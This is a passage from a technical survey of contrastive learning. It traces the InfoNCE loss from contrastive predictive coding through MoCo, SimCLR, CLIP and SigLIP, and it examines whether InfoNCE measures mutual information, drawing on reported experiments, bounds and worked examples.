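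Later writers often combine the two histories. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists the pairwise, triplet and N-pair losses, along with noise-contrastive estimation, as steps towards InfoNCE. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) treats "InfoNCE" and "multi-class N-pair loss" as two names for one loss, though it notes that Sohn used labels. The paper that introduced InfoNCE, *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), cites noise-contrastive estimation as the basis of its loss. It mentions earlier triplet losses but cites neither Sohn nor neighbourhood components analysis.

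## How did contrastive predictive coding turn the idea into a way of learning representations?

The N-pair loss uses labels to decide which images belong together. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the method for which van den Oord and colleagues introduced the InfoNCE loss in 2018, uses the order of the data instead. A network is given part of a recording, image or text and is trained to identify the piece that comes next in a set that also includes pieces from elsewhere. This needs no labels, so the training data can be any collection of raw speech, pictures or books.

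### Predicting without generating

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) uses the context c to predict a vector that represents a future piece x of a recording, rather than x itself. Van den Oord and colleagues considered it wasteful to model p(x|c), the distribution of x given c, because such a model has to account for every detail of x, and they wanted only what x and c have in common. An image, for example, can contain thousands of bits of information, while a label chosen from 1,024 categories contains only 10 bits. CPC also predicts several steps ahead, because neighbouring moments share a lot of local detail, while moments further apart share mainly features that change slowly, such as the intonation of a sentence.

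The method has four parts:

1. An encoder converts each piece of the input, such as 10 milliseconds of speech, into a vector z.
2. A context network reads these vectors in order and summarises everything so far in a vector c.
3. For each number of steps ahead, j, a matrix W_j turns c into a prediction. The score of a candidate piece is s = zᵀW_j c, the inner product of the candidate's vector and the prediction.
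4. The loss compares the score of the true future piece, x₀, with the scores of K pieces drawn at random from the data.

For one context, the InfoNCE loss is

−ln [exp(s(x₀, c)) / Σ exp(s(xᵢ, c))],

where the sum runs over all K + 1 candidates. (Van den Oord and colleagues write N for K + 1.) Minimising its average trains the encoder, the context network and the matrices together.

Suppose K = 3, the true piece scores 3, and the three negatives score 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the softmax gives the true piece a probability of 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. A network that could not tell the candidates apart would give all four the same score, so the probability would be 1/4 and the loss ln 4, or 1.39. In general, the chance-level loss is ln(K + 1), which is 4.2 with 63 negatives and 11.1 with 65,536, so a loss value means little unless one knows K.

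### The optimal score

The best possible scores follow from Bayes' rule, as they did for the ranking objective in language models. The noise distribution is now p(x), the marginal distribution of the data, which describes how common x is when one ignores the context. The loss is therefore smallest when the softmax gives each candidate a probability proportional to its density ratio p(x|c)/p(x), which happens when

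exp(s(x, c)) = a(c) × p(x|c)/p(x).

Here a(c) can be any positive number that depends only on the context, because it cancels from the softmax.

The logarithm of the optimal score is the pointwise mutual information of x and c plus a constant that can differ between contexts. Word2vec's optimal scores are nearly the same, but its binary objective sets the constant to −ln K, where K is the number of negatives. The optimum of InfoNCE does not depend on that number. Van den Oord and colleagues also used the loss to derive a lower bound on the mutual information between x and c.

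### What changed from 2010

InfoNCE is the ranking objective with a particular noise distribution and without the correction for it. Jozefowicz and colleagues subtracted ln p_n from each score so that the scores would describe p(w|c). Van den Oord and colleagues let the score describe the density ratio itself, so the noise density never appears in the formula. Oriol Vinyals worked on both papers, and the 2018 paper cites the earlier one. The differences from the original method are:

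| | Noise-contrastive estimation (2010) | InfoNCE (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A distribution that the user chooses | The data's own marginal, p(x) |
| Noise density | Known, and part of the classifier | Never evaluated |
| Normaliser | Estimated as a parameter | Cancels, and is never recovered |
| Result that the user keeps | The density model | The encoder |

The first change makes the rest necessary. Samples from p(x) are easy to get, since any other piece of data will do, but nobody has a formula for the density of natural speech. Without that formula, we can't multiply the estimated ratio by p(x) to get p(x|c), so there is no density to normalise.

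Using the marginal as noise also suits representation learning. The positive and the negatives are all real speech, so the network cannot tell them apart just by knowing what speech sounds like in general. It has to learn how x depends on c. In this respect CPC is closer to Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2009 paper than to their 2010 one, because the 2009 paper also used noise that shared the data's simpler properties and aimed to learn features rather than a density.

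### The experiments of 2018

Van den Oord and colleagues mostly tested the representations with a linear probe. They froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors using labelled data. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the relevant information in a simple form.

For speech, they trained on 100 hours of read English by 251 speakers and predicted 12 steps, or 120 milliseconds, ahead. One probe had to name the phone (the speech sound) and another the speaker. The baselines were an untrained network of the same design, standard hand-designed audio features (MFCC), and the same network trained with labels from the start. The accuracies in per cent were:

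| | Phone (41 classes) | Speaker (251 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6 | 1.9 |
| MFCC features | 39.7 | 17.6 |
| CPC | 64.6 | 97.4 |
| Trained with labels | 74.6 | 98.5 |

A probe with one hidden layer raised phone accuracy to 72.5%, so the representations held some information that a linear probe could not extract. Predicting far enough ahead was essential, since a network that predicted only two steps ahead reached 28.5%, barely more than an untrained one.

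Phone accuracy also depended on the source of the negatives. It was 64.6% when they came from recordings by several speakers, including the current recording, but fell to 57.3% when the current recording was excluded. The network could then probably reject many negatives by voice alone, without any knowledge of phones. When all the negatives came from the same speaker, excluding the current recording made little difference: accuracy was 64.6% without it and 65.5% with it. Noise that is too easy to recognise thus harms representations as well as density estimates.

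For images, van den Oord and colleagues cut each picture into a 7 by 7 grid of overlapping squares and predicted lower rows from upper ones. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A linear probe labelled 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier method with a similar network, which had learned to colour grey pictures. The right label was among the probe's top five guesses for 73.6% of images, compared with 69.3% for a combination of four earlier methods.

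The results for text were less impressive. After training on books to predict the vectors of up to three future sentences, CPC beat skip-thought vectors, an earlier way of representing sentences, on four of five classification tasks. The largest gain was in classifying questions by type (96.8% against 91.4%). An improved version of skip-thought vectors beat CPC on all four tasks for which its results were reported. In reinforcement learning, van den Oord and colleagues added the CPC loss to a standard agent in five three-dimensional games. After a billion frames, the added loss had improved performance in four games and made no difference in the fifth, which they suspected did not require memory.

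CPC thus worked on four kinds of data with little change, but a lower loss need not mean a better representation. In *Analysis of Predictive Coding Models for Phonemic Representation Learning in Small Datasets*, Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2020) trained CPC on 24 hours of French and 2.5 hours of Mandarin and measured how well its vectors separated phonemes. In French, the vectors stopped improving much after one pass through the data, while the loss kept falling for many more passes. The correlation between the loss and the error in telling phonemes apart was strongly positive in some runs and negative in others. It was consistently high for a rival method that predicted the sound features directly, but the CPC vectors were better on average.

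### Every image as its own class

Two months before CPC, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, learned representations with the original binary estimator instead of a ranking loss. They treated each of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet as a separate class and trained a network to identify each one. Their idea came from ordinary classifiers, which tend to confuse a leopard with a jaguar but not with a bookcase, even though the labels don't indicate which classes look alike. A network trained to tell individual images apart might similarly place images that look alike close together.

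If f is the network's vector for an image and vᵢ the stored vector of image i, the model is

P(i|f) = exp(vᵢ·f/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(vⱼ·f/τ) over all n images.

Every vector has 128 numbers and length 1, so the inner products lie between −1 and 1. Dividing by the temperature τ = 0.07 stretches this range to about ±14.3. Computing Z requires the vectors of all 1.28 million images, so Wu and colleagues kept them in a memory bank, a table that held each image's vector from the last time the network processed it. Summing over the whole table at every update was still too slow, so they used noise-contrastive estimation to avoid the full sum.

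The noise was uniform, with each image having probability 1/n, and there were K = 4,096 noise samples for each data sample. The classifier's probability that index i is data is then

P(i|f) / (P(i|f) + K/n).

The classifier gives data and noise equal probability when P(i|f) is 4,096/1,280,000, or 0.0032. This formula includes both the noise density and the normaliser, as it did in 2010. Wu and colleagues treated the normaliser, Z, as the same constant for every image and estimated it from random entries of the memory bank during the first batches.

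Mnih and Teh could fix Z at one because a language model can lower all its scores together until their exponentials sum to one. This can't work with vectors of length 1, which can't all point away from one another. The average inner product over all pairs in a set, including each vector paired with itself, is never negative, so the average Z is at least n, which is 1.28 million here.

Wu and colleagues could compare the estimator with the full softmax on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images. When they classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours, accuracy was 42.5% with K = 1, 63.4% with K = 10, 78.4% with K = 512 and 80.4% with K = 4,096, compared with 80.8% for the full softmax. The gap was larger with a linear classifier, which reached 70.2% with K = 4,096 and 75.4% with the full softmax.

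On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 54.0% accuracy with a linear classifier and 46.5% with nearest neighbours. The linear result is higher than CPC's 48.7%, though the networks and test details differed. These results don't suggest that the binary estimator was the weaker choice, but most later researchers combined Wu and colleagues' task of recognising individual images with CPC's ranking loss.

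### Queues and batches

In the methods that followed, a positive pair is usually two views of the same image, such as two random crops. The main question was where to find enough negatives. Contrastive multiview coding, published by Yonglong Tian and colleagues in 2019, kept the memory bank but used different views. According to *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), it splits an image into brightness and colour and uses these as the two views.

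A memory bank gives plenty of negatives, but many of them are out of date because the network has changed since it computed them. Momentum Contrast (MoCo), introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), replaces the bank with a queue of vectors from the 65,536 most recent images, or 256 batches of 256. A second encoder computes these vectors. After each update, its parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's, so it changes slowly and the vectors in the queue remain comparable. In a test with 4,096 negatives, lowering the 99.9% to 90% reduced accuracy from 59.0% to 55.2%, and training failed when the second encoder was a direct copy of the main one.

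With the full queue, MoCo reached 60.6% on ImageNet. A memory bank with the same loss and the same number of negatives reached 58.0%, so the queue and the slow encoder added 2.6 points. He and colleagues also reproduced Wu and colleagues' binary version, which reached 54.3%, 3.7 points below the memory bank with InfoNCE. That difference can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the binary version had 4,096 negatives and the InfoNCE version had 65,536, and more negatives helped every InfoNCE variant that He and colleagues tried.

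*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which takes its negatives from the current batch instead of a store of old vectors. It makes two views of every image in the batch and uses all views of the other images as negatives. A batch of 8,192 images gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives, all computed by the current encoder, but needs far more hardware. The best SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy, the same as a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels.

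Most of that progress came from changes other than the negatives. MoCo's accuracy with the same ResNet-50 rose from 60.6% to 71.1% when the group behind it adopted SimCLR's stronger image distortions and a small extra network. The distortions matter because two crops of one picture usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram is enough to tell pictures apart. A network can therefore find the positive without recognising any object, unless the colours are randomly changed. Chen and colleagues also found that a network trained with only one kind of distortion could pick out the positive almost perfectly and still learn poor representations.

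The extra network, called a projection head, sits between the encoder and the loss. After training, Chen and colleagues discarded it and kept the encoder's output, which worked better in other tasks than the projected vectors that enter the density ratio. SimCLR became the usual starting point for later work, and *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses it as the main example.

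### Images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same loss to pictures and their captions from the web. The model is trained to match each image in a batch to its own caption among all the captions, and each caption to its own image among all the images. The loss is the average of the softmax losses for these two tasks. To classify a new picture without further training, one writes a caption for every class and picks the caption with the highest score. The share of pictures classified correctly this way is the zero-shot accuracy.

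CLIP is trained to rank captions for each image and images for each caption. The first loss determines the score up to a constant for each image, and the second up to a constant for each caption. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a score that is optimal for both would equal the pointwise mutual information of image and caption plus one unknown constant shared by all pairs.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, went back to a binary objective, which asks of every possible pair in the batch whether the image and the caption belong together. In their method, SigLIP, the log-odds that image i and caption j match are

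t × (xᵢ·yⱼ) + b,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are vectors of length 1. The scale t (the inverse of a temperature) and the bias b are both learned. Since every pair has its own term in the loss, a computer can process the batch in small blocks without ever storing the whole table of scores. On four chips, SigLIP could use batches of 4,096 pairs, and a comparable CLIP model only 2,048.

In a batch of n pairs, each image has one matching caption and K = n − 1 mismatched ones. As in word2vec, the true log-odds of a match are the pointwise mutual information minus ln K, where ln K is 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. The bias b supplies both −ln K and the single number that CLIP leaves undetermined, which corresponds to the free normaliser c in the original noise-contrastive method.

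Zhai and colleagues did not derive the bias this way. They cite van den Oord and colleagues but not Gutmann and Hyvärinen, and they introduced b because without it the many negatives caused large corrections at the start of training. They initially set b to −10, which is close to the value given by the formula. If all the inner products start near zero, the initial loss per image in a batch of 32,768 is then about 11.5. With b = 0 it would be about 22,700, nearly all of it from negatives. When Zhai and colleagues left out some of the negatives, the learned bias was higher, as expected of a term that contains −ln K.

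In a small test, starting the bias at −10 gave a zero-shot accuracy of 63.0% on ImageNet, compared with 62.0% without a bias and 61.7% with a bias that started at zero. The effect on accuracy was modest, at least with the paper's usual starting value of 10 for t. When t started at 1, starting the bias at zero lowered accuracy by 7 points.

They also compared the binary loss with CLIP's softmax loss at different batch sizes. After training on 9 billion examples, the zero-shot accuracies were:

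| Pairs per batch | Binary | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| 8,000 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| 16,000 | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| 32,000 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| 98,000 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 307,000 | 71.6 | 72.6 |

The binary loss did better than the ranking loss with small batches and slightly worse with very large ones. Jozefowicz and colleagues had found that models learned faster on words with the ranking loss, so neither objective is better in general. More negatives stopped helping beyond a certain point. In theory a larger K never hurts, but that assumes a fixed amount of data and training to the optimum. Here the total number of examples was fixed, so a larger batch also meant fewer updates.

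With about 16,000 negatives per positive, Zhai and colleagues could discard nearly all the negatives with little loss of accuracy, provided that they kept the hardest ones. Keeping only the easiest ones did not work at all.

SigLIP 2, released in 2025, kept the binary loss. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), which adapts such models to new kinds of images, people typically use SigLIP for classification by applying a softmax to the scores of all the classes. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. It matters for training and for judging whether a single pair matches, but not for choosing among captions.

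### InfoNCE in 2025 and 2026

InfoNCE and its close variants remain common. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) call InfoNCE the standard contrastive objective and say it is central to many influential methods for images, language and both together.

Researchers now also use the InfoNCE loss where there is no encoder to train. Kim, Um and Ye (2025), in *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization*, used it to make an image generator produce more varied pictures from one prompt. The generator gradually turns random numbers into a picture, and they adjusted the starting numbers for a small batch of pictures to lower the loss. The positive for each set of numbers was an early estimate of the picture it would originally have produced, and the negatives were the corresponding estimates for the rest of the batch. The method uses the loss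 only to push the pictures apart while keeping each close to its first version, so it doesn't need an estimated density ratio.

Erol and colleagues proposed a correction to the loss itself. They start from a known result about choices in which each candidate's score receives an independent random disturbance and the highest total wins. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit, the probability of winning is exactly the softmax. But most contrastive methods use the cosine similarity, the inner product of unit vectors, which can't exceed 1, and the hardest negatives lie close to that limit. According to extreme value theory, which studies the statistics of maxima, the largest values of a bounded quantity often follow a different law, the Weibull type, which depends on the distance to the limit.

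This suggests replacing the usual term s/τ in the softmax with −β ln(1 − s), where s is now the cosine similarity. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 then multiplies a candidate's odds by 10 if β = 1, because its distance to the limit shrinks tenfold. With the usual term and τ = 0.5, the same change multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The corrected loss, WEINCE, uses a weighted average of the two terms:

(1 − λ) s/τ − λβ ln(1 − s).

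It estimates λ and β separately for each image from the most similar negatives in the batch. If none of these come near the limit, λ is close to zero and the loss is almost the ordinary one.

Erol and colleagues tested whether real scores behave this way by fitting a single λ for each dataset and network, using networks already trained with InfoNCE. The best values lay between 0.33 and 0.50, and the mixture predicted the positive better than a softmax with its own fitted temperature. They then trained new networks with WEINCE. On CIFAR-100, linear accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.3% with a small network and from 51.2% to 56.0% with a larger one. On most of the other image sets, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rose by 3.4 points with one network but fell by 0.1 with another, so the improvement is slightly less consistent than they state. The correction added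 less than 1% to the training time in the case they measured.

The Gumbel argument doesn't undermine InfoNCE, because the derivation from Bayes' rule doesn't use it. For any distributions of data and noise, the softmax of the true log density ratios gives the right probabilities. The correction changes how the model converts a similarity into an estimated ratio. With the usual conversion and τ = 0.5, the model can make one candidate at most e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as another. Even a perfect encoder with 510 negatives could therefore give the positive a probability of only about 10%. The logarithmic term removes this limit.

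A lower temperature would also raise the ceiling. Erol and colleagues kept τ at 0.5 when they trained on images, so tuning the temperature might give some of the same gain. Their test on sentences used τ = 0.05, where the ceiling hardly matters, and the score on a standard test of sentence similarity still rose from 71.7 to 76.4, although it varied by several points between runs. All of the image experiments were small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the correction helps a model as large as CLIP or SigLIP.

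## Does InfoNCE measure mutual information?

Mutual information is the average of the pointwise mutual information ln [p(x|c)/p(x)] over true pairs of x and c. It is zero if x and c are independent. If c settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question about x and nothing else, it is one bit, or 0.69 nats. If L is the average InfoNCE loss with K negatives, van den Oord and colleagues stated that the mutual information I satisfies

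I ≥ ln(K + 1) − L.

A lower loss then guarantees more information. The inequality is correct, but it is a poor way to measure information. Many researchers thought this guarantee was why contrastive learning works, but later experiments cast doubt on that explanation.

### The bound and its ceiling

The 2018 derivation replaced the sum of the negatives' density ratios with K, which is only its average value. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof without this approximation. The following version is shorter than theirs but relies on the same symmetry between the candidates:

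1. For a given context, the candidates have the distribution P = p(x₀|c) p(x₁) … p(x_K), where x₀ is the positive.
2. Let Q = p(x₀) p(x₁) … p(x_K) × (K + 1) exp(s(x₀, c)) / Σ exp(s(xᵢ, c)). If all the candidates came from p(x), they would be interchangeable, so the softmax would give x₀ an average share of 1/(K + 1). Q therefore sums to one and is a probability distribution.
3. The average of ln(P/Q) under P is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Averaged over contexts, it equals I − (ln(K + 1) − L), so I is at least ln(K + 1) − L.

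The proof works for any score function and any K, provided that the negatives are independent draws from p(x).

Because the loss is never negative, the bound cannot exceed ln(K + 1). With 1,024 candidates it is at most 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. This limit doesn't matter when the mutual information is small. For example, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies InfoNCE to physical systems in which the mutual information is at most a few bits. The limit is a problem for images. If any crop of an ImageNet picture is enough to identify it among the 1.28 million training images, two crops of the same picture share at least 20 bits, but with MoCo's 65,536 negatives the bound cannot exceed about 16 bits.

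### Why information looked like the explanation

In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle of choosing the representation that has the most mutual information with the input. InfoNCE seemed to put this into practice. Encoding cannot create information, so two encoded vectors share at most as much information as the original inputs. Raising the bound on what the vectors share should therefore make the encoders keep what the inputs have in common. This would also explain why more negatives helped, since they raise the maximum value the bound can take, and van den Oord and colleagues recommended using many for this reason.

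Other methods were explicitly designed to maximise mutual information. Hjelm and colleagues introduced Deep InfoMax in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), which trains an encoder to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between an image and its representation. They found that using the whole image was often not enough to learn useful features, so they also developed a local version that maximises the mutual information between the final vector and the features of each part of the image, taken from an earlier layer. Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter extended the local version in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2019) by comparing two separately distorted copies of each image at several scales.

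Maximising mutual information cannot by itself favour a useful representation over a useless one, because any reversible transformation of a representation preserves its mutual information. For example, a losslessly compressed image file contains exactly as much information as the original picture, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file's raw bits than on the pixels. Linsker had already addressed this difficulty by adding constraints.

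### Bias, variance and the limits of any bound

Poole and colleagues tested several estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors, whose mutual information can be calculated from a formula. With batches of 64, the InfoNCE estimate varied little but levelled off at ln 64, or 4.2 nats. Above that level, the error grew by one nat for each additional nat of true mutual information.

The main alternative was the NWJ bound, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, which has no such ceiling:

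I ≥ (average of s over true pairs) − (1/e) × (average of exp(s) over independent pairs).

The best score function for the NWJ bound is 1 + ln [p(x|c)/p(x)]. It has no free constant, so the score function must be self-normalised, which Poole and colleagues compare to the language models of Mnih and Teh. With the best score function, the estimate is correct on average. But the bound's second term depends on rare pairs with very large density ratios, as in importance sampling, so the estimate varies widely when the mutual information is high and the batch is small.

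Poole and colleagues then constructed bounds between the two, using a weight α that raises the ceiling to ln((K + 1)/α), an increase of 4.6 nats at α = 0.01. This setting gave the best estimates in a harder test, in which they mixed the coordinates of one vector and cubed the results. No method was both accurate and stable when the mutual information was high and the batch was small.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that every estimator with a general guarantee has a similar limit. Suppose a method estimates mutual information from N pairs and, for every possible distribution, its estimate is no higher than the true value at least 99% of the time. If N is at least 50, the estimate is then at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, however high the true value is. For a million pairs, this limit is about 33 nats, or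 47 bits.

The reason is easiest to see for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a known distribution p from an unknown distribution q. We can replace q with a mixture in which each sample comes from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture include none from p, so they look like samples from q. But the divergence of p from the mixture is at most ln N, because the mixture's density is at least 1/N times that of p. If a method's estimate is almost never too high for the mixture, it must therefore usually be at most ln N for q too. As *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts it, the required sample size is exponential in the mutual information.

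The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos also proposed a method without a guarantee. It fits one probability model to x and another to x given c, and takes the difference between their average log losses, which estimates a difference of entropies. They compared it with the other methods on 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, using 128 pairs per training step. The estimates in nats were:

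| True information | InfoNCE | NWJ | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.25 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 50.46 | 104.18 |

These results are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the true mutual information. The last column gives results for models with the correct Gaussian form, but models with the wrong form did almost as well. This method needs normalised models of x, which noise-contrastive methods were designed to avoid.

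On real text, it estimated about 55 bits of mutual information between an English sentence and its German translation, and 120 bits between two related news articles. InfoNCE would need more than 10¹⁶ candidates to give a lower bound of 55 bits.

### Information without useful features

These limits do not refute the information account of representation learning, because a poor measurement can still be a good training signal. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested that account directly in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder for each half to maximise the InfoNCE or NWJ estimate of the information between them. They then used a linear classifier to identify the digit from the vector for the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier scored about 85% on the raw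 pixels of the top half, and networks trained with labels reached about 94%.

In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible by design, so the mutual information between the two vectors was the same regardless of the parameters. Training on the exact mutual information would therefore have taught the encoders nothing. Yet both the estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose during training. Tschannen and colleagues also trained an encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recognize. The classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on raw pixels, although the encoder still preserved all the information.

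These experiments used a bilinear score function, as CPC did. Training could raise the estimate only by rearranging the vectors so that this simple function could match the halves better, which tightened the bound without changing the mutual information.

The next experiment used encoders that could be invertible or non-invertible. They initially passed the pixels through almost unchanged, which already preserved all the information, but became steadily harder to invert as the estimate and the accuracy rose.

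Tschannen and colleagues then varied the score function. A more flexible function can give a tighter bound, so it should improve the representations if their quality depends on mutual information. They compared the bilinear function with a small neural network that took both vectors as input. With the NWJ estimate, the network gave the tighter bound, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear function gave the loosest bound and the best representations.

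Representations also differed in quality when their mutual information bounds were equal. Tschannen and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected encoders until both reached the same estimate of 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better accuracy, although the two did equally well when trained with labels.

Practical methods also often break the condition under which InfoNCE is a lower bound. In a test with Gaussian data, Tschannen and colleagues made the pairs in each batch depend on a shared random value, and the estimate rose above the true mutual information. Negatives that all come from the same speaker, as in some of van den Oord and colleagues' speech tests, break the condition in a similar way. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* gives a counterexample in which carefully selected negatives can make the error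 arbitrarily large. If every negative has a much lower score than the positive, the loss is close to zero even if x and c are independent.

These experiments show that more information, or a tighter bound on it, is not enough to explain good features. They do not show that information is irrelevant, because they used small images and judged the representations only by linear classification. Tschannen and colleagues suggested metric learning as a better explanation, since InfoNCE with one shared encoder and an inner-product score is Sohn's N-pair loss. A simple score function is a natural way to measure similarity, though it makes information harder to estimate.

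### What InfoNCE measures exactly

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that InfoNCE measures the K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence (in this name, K counts all the candidates). If the positive is at a random position among the K + 1 candidates, each position gives a different distribution of candidate sets. The divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of these K + 1 distributions from their average. With the best possible scores, ln(K + 1) − L equals this divergence exactly.

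The divergence is the mutual information between the candidate set and the position of the positive, not between x and c. This explains the ceiling, because specifying one of 1,024 positions takes only 10 bits.

For example, let x be the suit of a card drawn from a standard pack, and let the context c identify that suit, so x and c share 2 bits of mutual information. With four candidates, the ceiling on the InfoNCE estimate is also 2 bits. But each of the three negatives has a one-in-four chance of being the same suit as the positive, and no score function can then tell them apart. The average loss is therefore at least 0.68 bits, so the estimate is at most 1.32 bits. With 64 candidates, the estimate is at most 1.97 bits.

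Ryu and colleagues also give a general upper limit. If the divergence of p(x|c) from p(x) is D bits, they state that InfoNCE cannot exceed

D − log₂(1 + (2^D − 1)/(K + 1)).

For D = 2 this gives about 1.19 bits with four candidates in total and 1.93 with 64. Both figures are too low, since the card example exceeds them. Jensen's inequality relates the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average, and the proof applies it in the wrong direction. The broader conclusion is still correct. With any finite number of candidates, InfoNCE falls short of the mutual information unless x and c are independent.

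### Adding an anchor

One could avoid the bound by taking the log density ratio from the trained score function and averaging it over true pairs. InfoNCE does not allow this, because its scores contain an unknown constant for each context. Ryu and colleagues fix the constant by adding an "anchor" class to the classification task. Some candidate sets now contain only noise, and the model can answer that there is no positive. Such sets are ν times as common as sets with the positive in any given position. If r(xᵢ) is the model's density ratio for candidate i, the probabilities are

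- positive at position i: r(xᵢ) / (ν + Σ r)
- no positive: ν / (ν + Σ r)

where the sums run over all the candidates.

Suppose two candidates have density ratios of 10 and 1, as in the earlier example of two words, and ν = 1. The first candidate is the positive with probability 10/12, the second with probability 1/12, and there is no positive with probability 1/12. If the model doubles both ratios, the probabilities become 20/23, 2/23 and 1/23. The odds between the candidates are still 10 to 1, so the InfoNCE loss does not change. But the probability of "no positive" has fallen from 8% to 4%, which no longer matches how often such sets occur. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with any positive ν therefore recovers the ratios exactly.

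Under the same formula, InfoNCE's ranking objective and the original binary objective are two settings of one classification task. When ν = 0, every set contains a positive and the objective is InfoNCE. When each set has only one candidate, the probability that it is data is r/(r + ν), which is Gutmann and Hyvärinen's binary classifier with ν noise samples per data sample and r = p_m/p_n.

Ryu and colleagues extend the family further by changing the loss. A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic loss, grades probability forecasts so that the true probabilities have the best expected score. When ν is positive, any rule for which the true probabilities are the only optimum also recovers the correct density ratios. The excess loss of an imperfect model is a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated ratios, averaged over noise. This extends Gutmann and Hirayama's result from single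 points to sets of candidates.

### Better estimates but no better features

Ryu and colleagues tested the anchored version on Gaussian vectors, images of digits and numerical representations of film reviews. The benchmark controls how the pairs depend on each other, so the researchers knew the true mutual information, which they varied from 2 to 10 bits. Averaged over 20 runs, the anchored estimates followed the true values most closely on all three kinds of data and varied little. The version with a single candidate did about as well on the Gaussian vectors but worse on the images and text. Since the anchored estimate is not a lower bound, McAllester and Stratos's limit does not apply to it, but it could overestimate the mutual information.

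More accurate ratios also helped to predict which proteins interact. Ryu and colleagues estimated the pointwise mutual information of protein pairs and predicted an interaction when it exceeded a threshold. They measured how often an interacting pair scored higher than a non-interacting one, where chance would give 0.5. The anchored version reached 0.80 for enzymes called kinases and their targets, compared with 0.77 for the single-candidate version. For ligands and receptors, the figures were 0.97 and 0.95. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially for kinases. Ordinary InfoNCE is unsuitable for this task because its scores contain different unknown constants, so one threshold cannot work for all of them.

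The anchor brought no such benefit in representation learning. Ryu and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 with batches of 256, and tested it with a linear classifier. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Objective | Correct label | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98 | 89.69 |
| InfoNCE with anchor | 65.74 | 89.24 |
| Squared ratios | 65.59 | 88.4 |
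| Logistic, single candidate | 61.69 | 87.33 |
| Spherical scoring rule with anchor | 4.33 | 17.91 |

The anchor removes an ambiguity from the density ratios but did not improve accuracy. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the unknown constants are either nearly the same for every context or irrelevant to the representation. The spherical rule also recovers the correct ratios in theory, but training with it failed almost completely, and they attribute this to difficult optimisation.

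They also suggest that comparing many candidates at once is important, because the logistic loss with a single candidate did 4 points worse than InfoNCE. But in their table, the squared-ratio objective, which is the polynomial estimator of Pihlaja and colleagues, came within 0.4 points of InfoNCE while also scoring one candidate at a time, which weakens this argument. However, it used a different temperature and treated the inner product as the ratio instead of its logarithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of candidates.

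Ryu and colleagues propose that the useful product of contrastive learning is a structured density ratio. The encoders have to represent the strength of association between x and c as an inner product of two fairly short vectors, much as word2vec approximately factorises a table of pointwise mutual information. This requires them to put the features that x and c share into a form that a simple function can use. The unknown constants do not affect the ranking of candidates within a context, so correcting them need not improve the vectors.

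This account also fits the experiments of Tschannen and colleagues. A flexible score function can model the association itself, so the encoders need to do less, while a bilinear one requires them to arrange the information. The anchor paper's direct evidence is limited to one small network and one dataset, but it agrees with the earlier finding that better estimates of information do not reliably produce better features.

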